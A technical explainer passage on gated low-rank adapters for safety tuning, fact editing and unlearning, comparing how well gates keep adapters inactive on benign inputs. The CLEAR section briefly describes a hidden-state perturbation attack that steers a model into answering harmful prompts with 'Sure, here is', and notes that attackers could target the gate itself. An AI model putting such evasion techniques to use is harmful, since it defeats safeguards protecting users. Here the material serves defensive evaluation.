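In the middle and late layers, the Llama gates were roughly twice as open on mathematics as on general text, but their averages on general text were still well above the starting value. The Mistral gates were, on average, almost equally open on code and general text, although code fully opened more of them. Mistral still kept its old abilities as well as Llama did, so much of the benefit on Mistral probably came from weakening the adapter on all inputs.

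The comparison may also make the Llama gates look better than they are. Zindari and colleagues measured them on mathematics answers in the same instruction format as the training data, but used raw encyclopedia passages for general text, so some of the gap could reflect the format. A deployed chat model also receives its benign traffic in the instruction format.

### What a hard cutoff would change

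A sigmoid never reaches zero, so DISeL changes the output of every adapted matrix for every token. A developer could instead set the gate to 0 below some threshold and to 1 above it. The software could then skip the adapter whenever the gate is 0, and the layer would compute exactly what the base model computes from the same input.

In the one-dimensional example, a cutoff at x = 0 raises the average squared error only slightly, from 0.0054 to 0.0058. About 98% of benign inputs then get exactly the base model's output. The other 2% get the adapter at full strength, whereas the soft gate would have applied it at between half and full strength.

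The benefit would be much smaller for a design with many gates, like DISeL. The Llama adapter has 32 layers, seven adapted matrices per layer and 32 components per matrix, or 7,168 gates per token. If each gate opened wrongly once in a thousand tokens, about seven would be open on an average token. Exact preservation requires every gate to be closed on the current token and on every earlier token it attends to, which is far easier to achieve with a single gate for the whole adapter.

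Hard gates are also harder to train. Training works by measuring how a small change to each parameter affects the error, but a small change to a hard gate's score usually has no effect on it. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by training the gate and the adapter separately. Their gate is a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state. In each training example, they mark the point just before the answer becomes clearly risky. The classifier learns to distinguish the hidden state at that point from states sampled from the prompt and from earlier in the answer. They then freeze the classifier and train the adapter to steer the answer toward safe content.

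When the classifier's score passes the threshold, the adapter turns on for a fixed number of tokens, and each new crossing restarts the count. The classifier uses the hidden state that the model has just computed its next-word probabilities from, so the adapter takes effect one token late. Marking the risky point earlier in the training examples would compensate for the delay but would also cause more leakage.

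The threshold has to suit the current version of the base model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates to the base model can change a fixed classifier's error rates.

### CLEAR: one score for the whole prompt

*CLEAR*, the soft-gated safety adapter from August 2026, trains on both unsafe prompts (132,778) and safe ones (128,781). All come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, and harmless prompts, some of which look harmful.

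The system processes each prompt twice. In the first pass, the adapter is off, and a small two-layer network computes a score between 0 and 1 from the hidden states at three layers. In the second pass, the adapter runs at a strength equal to that score. Because the adapter is off in the first pass, it can't influence its own gate.

Two losses train the gate. One is an ordinary classification loss, with extra weight on disguised harmful requests and on harmless prompts that look like them. The other compares each unsafe prompt u with each safe prompt s in the same training batch:

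penalty = max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

With a margin m of 0.7, an unsafe prompt scoring 0.8 and a safe one scoring 0.3 give a penalty of 0.2. The penalty is zero once the unsafe prompt scores at least 0.7 higher than the safe one, and it is largest for pairs in which the safe prompt scores higher. When *CLEAR* removed this second loss and the extra weights on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, needless refusals rose from 9.6% to 14.4% and successful attacks from 0% to 3.25%.

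The adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe answers. Its training data includes no harmless questions, so keeping the model's answers to them unchanged depends almost entirely on the gate.

The table compares the result with the base model, full fine-tuning and an ordinary LoRA that is always on. The HarmBench column gives the share of that benchmark's harmful requests that the model carried out. The two refusal columns come from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

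| Model | Method | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | base | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| | full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| | always-on LoRA | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| | CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | base | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
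| | full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| | always-on LoRA | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| | CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

CLEAR stopped nearly all the attacks on both models. On Llama, it scored 1.6 points below the base model on the math benchmark GSM8K, while the always-on LoRA scored 8.3 points below. On Gemma, it lost 4.9 points on GSM8K and refused twice as many safe prompts as the base model, more than either ungated method did.

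The refusal figures are somewhat rough because the test counts an answer as a refusal only if it begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An answer that politely changes the subject counts as compliance, and the training data include such answers. This may be why the always-on LoRA appears to refuse fewer unsafe prompts than the base Llama model, even though no HarmBench attack succeeded against it.

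### Why did MMLU fall?

On Llama, CLEAR lost 3.1 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while the always-on LoRA lost 2.6. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the half-point difference could be chance, but the 3.1-point fall is too large for that. If the gate had been exactly zero, CLEAR would have given the base model's answers, so the adapter must have changed at least 3% of them.

One possible reason is that the gate opened too far. An MMLU prompt contains five solved exam questions followed by a new one, on subjects that include virology and computer security. This is unlike the prompts in WildJailbreak, and a classifier's scores on unfamiliar inputs are unpredictable. The other possibility is that the gate stayed fairly low but the adapter does a lot of damage even at low strength. The change to each layer is g times BAh, so training can make up for a small g with a larger BA.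 CLEAR's penalty on the size of the update limits this but doesn't prevent it.

Gate scores on the MMLU questions would help distinguish between these explanations, but *CLEAR* gives none for MMLU or GSM8K. It reports scores only for XSTest, the training prompts and a comparison of model sizes. Rerunning MMLU with the gate fixed at a few values would show how much the adapter hurts performance at each strength. Neither test would require new training.

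In the Gemma experiments, the GSM8K score was 34.4 when CLEAR's gate used hidden states from one layer rather than three, below the always-on LoRA's 38.2. Since the gate can't exceed 1, CLEAR's adapter did more harm at partial strength than the ordinary LoRA did at full strength. This fits with the adapter having been trained only on unsafe prompts. A better gate improved the GSM8K score on Gemma, but the MMLU score stayed between 55.4 and 55.6 for every gate design, about a point below the base model.

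### Model size and attacks on hidden states

*CLEAR* also covers four Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6–29% to 0.25% on the three smaller models and 2% on the largest. GSM8K and MMLU scores changed by at most 1.2 points, and hardly changed on the largest model.

The gate ranked prompts better as the models grew, but on the three smaller models the average score for unsafe prompts was only 0.07 to 0.09 higher than for safe ones, compared with 0.24 on the largest. A soft gate multiplies the adapter by its score, so with a gap of 0.09 the adapter ran at almost the same strength on both groups. The small models kept their abilities anyway, which suggests that the adapter did little harm there even when the gate left it active. *CLEAR* doesn't include an always-on LoRA for the Qwen models, so there is no way to tell how much the gate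 contributed. A hard threshold might make better use of these scores, because it needs only the ranking to be right.

In a final experiment, on Gemma, an attacker could change the hidden states directly. For each of 100 harmful prompts, the attack added a tiny vector to them at one layer. The vector was chosen in ten steps to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

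| Layer attacked | CLEAR | Always-on LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the model's input) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% |
| Middle | 7.1% | 48.0% | 35.0% |
| Final | 18.4% | 31.0% | 22.0% |

These figures don't isolate the gate's effect, because the CLEAR system in this test also had a defense that moved the altered hidden states back toward those of benign prompts, more strongly when the gate score was unusually high. The attack targeted only the model's answer. An attacker who knows about the gate could also try to lower its score.

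### Prompts, tokens, image regions and components

A gate that gives one score to a whole prompt takes little compute and is easy to log, but it can't treat the targeted and benign parts of an input differently. Suppose a developer has used a gated adapter to remove one celebrity from an image generator, and a user asks for a picture of that person next to someone else. The gate must either leave the adapter off, which lets the generator draw the celebrity, or turn it on and risk distorting the other person.

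Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gate each region of the image separately. Inside the generator, every region has its own vector X. Their method replaces it with

(1 − s)X + s(PX + b)

where s is the gate. P and b remove the main directions associated with the target and substitute those of a more general concept, such as "a person". The gate measures how far X extends along the direction that distinguishes the target from celebrities in general, and opens if the result exceeds a threshold.

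The software generates a few images of the target and of similar people who should stay, then computes the gate's parameters directly from them, without training in the usual sense. It sets the threshold a little above the highest scores typical of the people to keep. The gate is a sigmoid steep enough to act almost like a switch.

Lee and colleagues removed 50 celebrities from an image generator and then requested pictures that each paired one of them with someone else. A face-recognition program identified the other person in 95.2% of images with the gate and 74.8% without it. The removed celebrity remained recognizable in 1.2% of images with the gate and 0.7% without it, so the gate rarely failed to activate when it should have. A much stricter threshold raised the identification rate for the other person to 97.8%, but the removed celebrity then appeared in 6.5% of images.

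Recognizing a face is a coarse test of leakage, because a picture can change a lot and still show the same person. A region may also change even when the gate is closed on it, because later layers combine information from across the image. A change to one face can therefore affect the background.

For text, the counterpart of an image region is a token. Ma and colleagues gate each token so that the gate can respond to an answer as it develops. *GateRA* (Ou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gates each token to improve accuracy on the new task. Its adapter rescales the entries of W rather than adding BA to it, and a sigmoid gate sets the strength of this change for each token. An added penalty, which is largest when a gate is at 0.5 and smallest near 0 or 1, pushes the gates toward fully open or fully closed. But the penalty is as low for a gate that is fully open on a benign token as for one that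 is closed, so the penalty in itself does nothing to prevent leakage. Ou and colleagues tested commonsense reasoning, conversation and mathematics after training on each, but did not measure the effect on unrelated abilities.

Component gates, as in DISeL, are finer still. They let the model use some of an adapter's components on code and others on algebra, but this leaves thousands of gates to check.

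| System | One gate value for each | Non-targeted examples used to set the gate | Exactly zero when closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | prompt | harmless prompts | no |
| Ma and colleagues | token | prompts and earlier parts of answers | yes |
| Ou and colleagues | token and matrix | none | no |
| Zindari and colleagues | token, matrix and component | none | no |
| Lee and colleagues | image region and layer | people similar to the target | nearly |

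The examples used to train a gate probably matter more than the level of detail for keeping an adapter inactive. A developer who trains a gate without benign inputs relies on luck to keep it closed on them. Even CLEAR's safe prompts cover only a narrow part of what a deployed model receives.

### When a constant gate does as well

A gated adapter can outperform an ungated one even if its gate ignores the input. The gate adds trainable parameters and changes how the adapter learns, and either effect might improve the score. To test whether access to the input helps, a developer can train a second adapter whose gates are learned constants. In principle, these constant gates don't expand what the adapter can compute, because the developer can multiply them into B after training.

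*KiRA* (Taki and Fattah, 2026) compared constant gates with input-dependent ones on three medical-image tasks and three language tasks. In classifying pictures of skin conditions, ordinary LoRA scored 80.35%, LoRA with constant gates scored 81.18%, and LoRA with input-dependent gates scored 81.25%. Across all six tasks, input-dependent gates on a low-rank adapter beat constant ones by 0.03 to 0.09 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Ou and colleagues found a larger effect with a different adapter, which scored 86.72% without a gate, 86.97% with a constant gate, and 87.53% with a gate that depended on the token.

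Taki and Fattah also prove a result about when input-dependent gates can't help. It concerns adapters whose gates each control a block of directions, so that the rank in use changes in steps of a fixed size, α. They estimate how much rank each input needs from the base model's gradients before any training. Let s be the standard deviation of this need across inputs. If the average need falls exactly on a step, then

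share of inputs that need an unusual number of open gates ≤ 4(s/α)²

When s is a tenth of a step, at most 4% of inputs need more or fewer open gates than usual. Taki and Fattah conclude that for the rest, the best input-dependent gate is the same as the best constant one. But their proof considers only the number of open gates. Two inputs could each need a different set of three open gates, and no constant gate could suit both.

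The bound becomes useless once s reaches half a step, because it allows every input to differ. The three language tasks had ratios of 0.47 to 0.59, so the theorem rules out almost nothing there. The experiments are better evidence. In Taki and Fattah's own adapter, input-dependent gates gained 0.14 to 0.73 points on the image tasks, where the ratio was above 1, and at most 0.07 points on the language tasks. When they made the steps smaller on one language task, the gain rose from 0.06 to 0.68 points. Smaller steps also gave the adapter more trainable parameters, which may explain part of the increase.

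These results don't show that a constant gate can keep an adapter inactive on benign traffic, because Taki and Fattah trained and tested each adapter on a single task, so every input was targeted. When benign inputs are included, the adapter strength needed ranges from zero to full. In the one-dimensional example, the best constant gate is ½, and its error is about 230 times that of the best input-dependent gate.

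The constant-gate comparison would still be a useful check on DISeL and CLEAR, neither of which includes one. If a Mistral adapter with its gates fixed at their average values preserved the model's old abilities as well as the learned gates do, the developer could use those constants, merge the adapter into the base weights and avoid computing the gates. The adapter would then run on every input, so it would never be inactive.

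## Gates that compare a query with stored examples

A gate can also compare a query's hidden state with stored ones from inputs that need the adapter, as in the fact-editing system of Luo and colleagues. Unlike a learned classifier, a memory-based gate can work without benign examples, because it treats everything far from the stored cases as benign. This suits fact correction, where the targeted inputs are a list of specific questions that grows as people find errors. The difficulty is deciding how close a query must be to a stored case before the gate activates the adapter.

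### A radius around each correction

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced the gate that several later systems copied. GRACE corrects a deployed model one error at a time. It replaces a hidden state with a stored vector instead of adding BAh, so it is not a LoRA, but the same gate can control any adapter.

GRACE works at one chosen layer and keeps a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the error. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. The software finds it by 100 steps of gradient descent, adjusting the vector until the model gives the right answer. For a new query h, the software finds the nearest key and compares the distance with that key's radius:

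output = stored value, if the distance from h to the nearest key < that key's radius
output = layer(h), otherwise

In models that generate text, GRACE replaces only the vector at the last token of the prompt.

The radii change as corrections arrive. Let d be the distance from a new error to the nearest key, ε that key's radius, and ε₀ the starting radius for new keys. There are three cases:

- If d > ε + ε₀, the new region would not touch the old one, so GRACE adds a key with radius ε₀.
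- If the regions would overlap and both errors need the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius and adds no key.
- If the regions would overlap but the answers differ, GRACE adds a key and sets both radii to d/2.

In the second case, Hartvigsen and colleagues describe in their text enlarging the radius just enough to include the new error, but their printed algorithm adds ε₀ to the radius, which can make the region much larger.

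After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, GRACE had stored only 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 (out of 1) on the corrected questions, and its score on unrelated ones fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Leakage was much worse in a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court cases by topic. After 381 corrections on newer cases, its accuracy on older ones fell from 99% to 81%. Many of the older cases probably resembled the corrected ones closely enough to fall within a key's radius.

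### Selecting a LoRA block

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of gate to choose between LoRAs. It divides a large adapter into blocks and trains a separate block on each batch of corrections. With a rank of 2 per block and 100 corrections per batch, 1,000 corrections need ten blocks, or a total rank of 20.

MELO groups nearby keys that need the same answer into a cluster, which has a center (the average of its keys) and a radius. Each key stores the number of the block trained on it. For a new query, the software finds the nearest cluster. If the query is within the radius, the software looks up the closest key in the cluster and loads its block. Otherwise it loads zeros:

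BA = the block's matrices, if the distance to the center ≤ the cluster's radius
BA = 0, otherwise

Loading zeros has the same effect as setting g to 0. The keys come from a layer before the adapted ones, so the gate's input is the base model's own hidden states. For a query outside every radius, MELO therefore computes the same output as the base model. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the score on unrelated questions stayed at 0.72, the same as the unedited model's, when the rank of the blocks changed, as one would expect if the gate stayed closed on those questions. On the Supreme Court classifier, MELO's accuracy on older cases was 96%, compared with GRACE's 81%.

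A radius is meaningful only for the model and layer that produced the hidden states. Yu and colleagues used a starting radius of 1 for two of their models, 10 for a third and 75 for a fourth. They also found that performance on unrelated questions dropped sharply when they took the keys from the first layer, which mostly reflects surface wording.

### When the wrong query is closer

Suppose a developer corrects the model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" and gives the new key a radius of 1. One user rephrases the prompt, and another asks about Portsmouth. The distances here are invented.

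| Query | Distance from key | Radius 0.8 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" | 1.2 | missed | missed | correct |
| "The twin city of Portsmouth is" | 0.9 | correct | leaks | leaks |

At a radius of 1, the gate wrongly opens for the unrelated query and stays closed for the paraphrase. A smaller radius would fix the first error and a larger one the second, but no radius fixes both, because the unrelated query is closer to the key than the paraphrase is.

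The three sentences come from *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024). In the three language models they examined, the researchers found that prompts that shared words with a correction but meant something different were often closer to it than its paraphrases were. They call this lexical bias, and it affects both GRACE and MELO.

The rules for updating radii don't solve the problem. Suppose a user reports the missed paraphrase as an error. It needs the same answer as the existing key, and its distance, 1.2, is less than 1 + 1, so GRACE enlarges the radius to 1.2 and adds no key. Another user then reports that the model gives Pittsburgh's twin city for Portsmouth. This error is at distance 0.9 and needs a different answer, so GRACE adds a key for it and sets both keys' radii to 0.45. The Pittsburgh paraphrase is now outside its key's radius again, and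 because GRACE never stored a separate key for it, the correction is lost. MELO stores a key for each correction, but when a cluster shrinks, it deletes any keys that fall outside. Yu and colleagues found that larger starting radii produced fewer clusters but more of these conflicts, and so more forgotten corrections.

Rizwan and colleagues address this by training a small network to transform the hidden states, then measuring distance in the transformed space. The network moves paraphrases toward a correction and lookalikes away from it. Each correction gets its own radius, equal to the distance of its farthest training paraphrase plus a margin. The margin is still a compromise, because new paraphrases tended to be farther away than the training ones and new lookalikes tended to be closer. The developer also has to supply paraphrases and lookalikes for training, which gives up the main convenience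 of a memory-based gate.

### More keys, more false matches

Even if each key rarely matches a benign query, a long list of keys may do so often. With equal radii, the gate opens whenever a query is close enough to any key. If each of n keys matches a share q of benign traffic, and the matches are independent, then

leakage rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1 in 100,000, the rate is 0.001% with one key, about 1% with 1,000 keys, and 9.5% with 10,000.

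Real matches are not independent, because keys on the same subject cover some of the same queries, so the total is lower than the formula gives. However, q may be larger than a developer expects, because people are likely to ask about the subjects on which the model needed correcting. To keep the rate constant as the list grows, a developer has to shrink the radii, which makes the gate miss more paraphrases.

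Merging keys slows the growth only when many corrections share an answer. Rizwan and colleagues found that GRACE needed 658 entries for 1,000 corrections from zsRE, a set of factual questions with many repeated answers. It needed 1,682 entries for 300 corrections from CounterFact, a set of invented facts with more varied wording, because GRACE must also store paraphrases to recognize them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* that memory-based editors have little leakage but struggle to scale to large numbers of edits.

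### One detector for each unlearning request

A gate can also compare a query with a collection of examples. O3, the unlearning system of Gao and colleagues, handles a series of requests to forget different material. For each request, it trains an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike a given set of examples. Here the examples are the material to forget, so the adapter should act on inputs that the detector classifies as similar to them.

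The detector is a separate, smaller language model that processes the prompt. At each of its layers, the software measures the distance from the prompt's vector to the average of the forgotten examples, adjusted for how widely they vary in each direction. It also measures the prompt's similarity to the closest example. The software combines these into one score per layer, and a standard algorithm fits a sphere around the scores of the forgotten examples. The final result for a new prompt is the distance from its scores to the surface of that sphere.

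O3 then converts the distance to a weight:

w = sigmoid(10 × (1 − |p − p′|))

Here p is the share of forgotten examples with a smaller distance than the prompt's, estimated from a smooth curve fitted to their distances. The software computes p′ the same way, after reflecting the prompt's distance across the curve's midpoint. A prompt at the midpoint has p = p′ = 0.5, which gives a weight of almost exactly 1.

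All requests share a single adapter, and O3 multiplies it by the largest weight from any detector. If three detectors give 0.55, 0.52 and 0.98, the adapter is multiplied by 0.98. Adding a detector can raise this maximum but never lower it, so leakage can grow with the number of requests, as it does with the number of keys.

There was little sign of this when Gao and colleagues taught a model about invented authors and then had it forget some of them over three requests. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on material it was supposed to keep.

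| Questions about | Before | After 1 request | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other invented authors | 85.8 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| real authors | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| world facts | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.1 |

Accuracy on the authors in the third request fell from 85.3% to 15.5%. SOPO, an ungated method that also trained on material to keep, left accuracy on those authors at 34.5% and reduced accuracy on the other invented authors to 80.2%.

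O3's losses were small, but they were largest on the questions most like the forgotten ones. In the third round, the detector ranked a forgotten example above a question about another invented author 93.0% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a question about world facts. O3 did less well at sorting users' requests by intent. After three rounds, the model still correctly classified 40.6% of the requests it was meant to forget, and its accuracy on similar requests it was meant to keep had fallen from 99.8% to 97.8%.

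These scores are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. For a prompt unlike any forgotten example, p is close to 1 and p′ is close to 0, so the weight is sigmoid(0), or 0.5. That is the lowest value the formula can give, so the adapter would run at half strength or more on every input. Either the software uses a different formula, or the adapter does little on unrelated questions even at half strength. A test with the adapter always on would help show which is true.

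An adapter can have a large effect even at half weight. In *Rotation Control Unlearning*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a successor to O3 and measured how the effect of their adapter changed with its weight. On science questions, the adapter did almost nothing below a weight of 0.3 and had its full effect from about 0.5. They also criticize O3 because setting its conversion from detector score to weight takes extensive experimentation.

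Gao and colleagues also tried a hard gate, which loaded the adapter only when a prompt's distance fell within the range seen among the forgotten examples. Accuracy on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science, was 83.0% with this gate and 80.9% with the soft one, so the soft gate probably let the adapter affect unrelated questions more. But the model still answered 38.0% of the forgotten training questions correctly with the hard gate, and only 9.3% with the soft one. This is odd, because the range should include all of those questions.

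### Adapters that each store one document

When each adapter stands in for a document, the gate has to select among many adapters and detect when none is needed. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles these tasks in two steps.

One method first trains a separate LoRA for each document. The base model answers questions with the document in its prompt, and the adapter learns to produce the same output probabilities without the document. A separate embedding model then converts texts into vectors and finds the document whose vector is closest to the query's. For questions about 355 story summaries, the closest document was the right one about 65% of the time. A small network that chose among the top three raised this to about 67%.

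Retrieval always returns something. A question about why people carry umbrellas has a closest story too, and loading that story's adapter can only get in the way. The second step is therefore a test of whether the adapter recognizes the question. The base model processes the prompt, the adapter runs for a single token, and the software computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

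The sum is over every token v that could come first in the answer. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Zheng and colleagues keep the adapter on if H is below a threshold of about 4, and otherwise discard the adapter's output and use the base model's answer. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 4 corresponds to an even choice among about 55 tokens.

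As in Activated LoRA, the adapter uses the base model's key-value cache for the prompt, so the adapter does not affect the output when the system falls back to the base model. The test adds about 1% to the computation.

Zheng and colleagues tested the gate on a mix of questions about the stories and questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that requires no document. "Always on" means using the closest document's adapter for every question. The story scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answers.

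| Model | Adapter | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Story questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | none | 85.18% | 14.40 |
| | always on | 72.40% | 25.67 |
| | gated | 79.44% | 26.30 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | none | 47.80% | 12.26 |
| | always on | 37.30% | 22.54 |
| | gated | 45.62% | 21.84 |

On CommonsenseQA, the gate recovered 8.3 of the 10.5 points lost on the smaller model but only 7.0 of the 12.8 lost on the larger one, where substantial leakage remained. The gate did little harm on the story questions and slightly improved the larger model's results, perhaps because it rejected some adapters for the wrong story.

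The entropy test relies on an adapter being confident about its own document and unsure about everything else. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this. When the base model had a document in its prompt, its first-token entropy was clearly lower on questions about the document than on unrelated ones. Without the document, there was no such gap. They train each adapter to imitate the base model with the document in its prompt, so the adapter should show the same gap.

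But the first token can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the document. If a request is to answer yes or no, repeat a word or continue a line of code, the first token may have low entropy under any adapter, and the gate would then leave the adapter on. The gate could also turn the adapter off for a question such as "How does the hero change?", which is about the story but has an answer that could reasonably begin with many different words.

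Even on these two kinds of question, the gate's accuracy at the best threshold averaged only about 79%. Accuracy changed little for thresholds between 3.75 and 4.25, so better tuning is unlikely to help much. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold using CommonsenseQA's training questions and tested it on other CommonsenseQA questions, which is a fair test for that dataset but not for other kinds of request.

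### Locality on realistic queries

Researchers who edit models use the term "locality" for the absence of leakage. They usually measure it by asking questions unrelated to the edit and checking whether the answers stay the same, or stay correct. They also measure generality, the share of paraphrases of the edited question that get the corrected answer.

Memory-based gates do very well on the usual locality tests. In *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a comparison of ten editing methods, GRACE's locality was perfect or nearly perfect on both datasets. Such results mean more when the unrelated questions resemble the edits. Rizwan and colleagues point out that zsRE's unrelated questions are general search queries that differ from the edits in both wording and meaning, so almost any moderate radius will exclude them. CounterFact's questions are closer to the Portsmouth example.

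These gates usually do worse on generality. In *PRISM Edit* (2026), a method that changes the model's weights did consistently better on paraphrases than GRACE and a similar system, WISE. The paper's explanation is that memory-based editors depend on how well an unseen input matches a stored entry.

A model can also answer badly when the gate opens at the right time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editors under conditions closer to real use. GRACE and WISE gave acceptable answers less than 5% of the time, both on the edited questions and on paraphrases, mainly because the edited models stated the correct answer and then added false information. Locality after a single edit remained good, but a locality test doesn't cover the targeted inputs, where these errors occurred.

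The most demanding locality tests come from Zhu, Wu and Shen's *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026). They made a series of corrections to four models that answer questions about medical images, and let the models write their answers freely. They compared GRACE with an ungated LoRA and with BalancEdit, a memory-based editor that sets a separate radius for each correction, using a paraphrase and a blank image as reference points. The first three rows of the table show the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. The last row shows the share of previously wrong answers that the edit fixed. The ranges cover the four models.

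| Test | GRACE | BalancEdit | Ungated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| same question, unrelated image | 28–71% | 34–52% | 46–69% |
| different question, same image | 33–67% | 55–77% | 3–11% |
| other findings on an image with several | 1–15% | 14–47% | 15–35% |
| reworded question, same image | 15–39% | 48–59% | 62–77% |

Both gates helped greatly when the image stayed the same and the question changed. When the question stayed the same and the image changed, GRACE preserved fewer answers than the ungated LoRA on three of the four models. Lexical bias may be the reason, since a repeated question could place the query near the stored key whatever the image shows. Doctors often ask the same standard question about many patients' scans, so this leakage would matter in practice.

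Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to these models' hidden states, which point in similar directions for all sorts of medical images and questions. Their average cosine similarity is around 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are 0.63 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular ones. Stored cases and unrelated queries therefore lie close together, so a small change in radius can admit or exclude many queries at once.

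How closely the vectors cluster varies between models, and so does the best radius. When Zhu and colleagues varied BalancEdit's radius setting on two of the models, the best values were far apart, and the same change could help one model and harm the other. The radius, like a classifier's threshold, therefore has to be set for the current base model.

They also tried a combination close to MELO, in which BalancEdit's gate switches LoRA adapters on and off. On the one model they tested, it had a better overall score than either BalancEdit or the ungated LoRA. It still had difficulty with images that showed several findings at once. Before any editing, the vectors for patients with one disease overlapped heavily with those for patients with several, so a radius wide enough to extend a correction from the first group to the second would also include cases that the correction should not affect.

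## Adapters built to cancel out on benign inputs without a separate gate

A developer can also leave out the gate, so the adapter runs on every token, and shape its weights to have almost no effect on benign inputs. As noted for the single linear layer, a fixed update does not have to compromise between targeted and benign inputs when the two use different directions. One approach restricts the update to directions that benign hidden states hardly use. Another trains the adapter so that the adapted model's outputs match the base model's on benign examples.

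### Null-space projection

Suppose a developer runs the base model on many benign prompts and records the vectors h that enter one weight matrix. For a direction u (a vector of length 1), u · h measures how far h extends along u, so the average of (u · h)² shows how much benign inputs use that direction. To find the little-used directions, the developer computes

S = average of hhᵀ

and its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, and so on, which are perpendicular to one another. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the average of (uᵢ · h)². The developer chooses a cutoff and builds a projection matrix from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below it:

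P = Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Multiplying h by P removes its components along the heavily used directions. The developer replaces an update Δ with ΔP. For a LoRA, BA becomes B(AP), which has no higher rank and can still be merged into the base weights.

If the eigenvalues below the cutoff are all exactly zero, Ph is zero for every sampled h, and the update does nothing to any of them. The directions in question form the null space of the sample. Usually the eigenvalues are small instead of zero, and the average squared change on the sample is

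average of ‖ΔPh‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ λ_max × s²

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue that the developer treated as zero, and s² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔP. A developer can therefore reduce this leakage by lowering the cutoff or by keeping the update small.

For example, if the states have three dimensions and the sampled benign states span the first two, the projection P keeps only the third, so an update row of (0.3, 0.1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2).

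| State | Added by the original row | Added by the projected row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), benign | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.1), benign but slightly shifted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, 1), targeted | 2.4 | 2 |

The projected row adds 0 on the sampled state but 0.2 on the shifted one. The leakage would be worse if targeted inputs had smaller values in the third dimension. If that value were only 0.2, the row would need a third entry of 10 to add the same 2, and it would add 1 on the shifted benign state.

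### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this projection to correct facts. It changes the base weights directly instead of adding a LoRA, but the same projection would work for either. It estimates the heavily used directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and sets the cutoff at 0.01. The update then minimizes the sum of its error on the new facts, its own size, and its effect on facts corrected earlier. P doesn't depend on the corrections, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it.

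The table shows their results after Llama 3 8B was given 2,000 corrections from CounterFact, 100 at a time. MEMIT is an older method that penalizes changes to preserved facts but has no projection. The first two rows show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and the third shows how often it still preferred the right answer about a similar subject.

| Questions | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
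|---|---|---|---|
| corrected facts | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| paraphrases | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| neighboring facts | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on all three, but still lost about 22 points on neighboring facts. On zsRE, whose unrelated questions have little in common with the corrections, it lost nothing. Fang and colleagues prove that the preserved facts stay unchanged when the null space is exact, but the proof doesn't cover a neighboring fact whose hidden state extends into the directions the update uses.

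### Does the projection do the work?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that AlphaEdit's projection matrix on Llama 3 barely differs from the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, because only a few dozen directions were above the cutoff for removal. When they turned the projection off and kept the penalty on the update's size, the results hardly changed over most of the range of penalties they tried. Changing the strength of the penalty made a large difference. When they lowered the cutoff so that the projection removed more directions, neighboring facts were preserved better, but the corrections succeeded much less often because the removed directions also carried information that the corrections needed.

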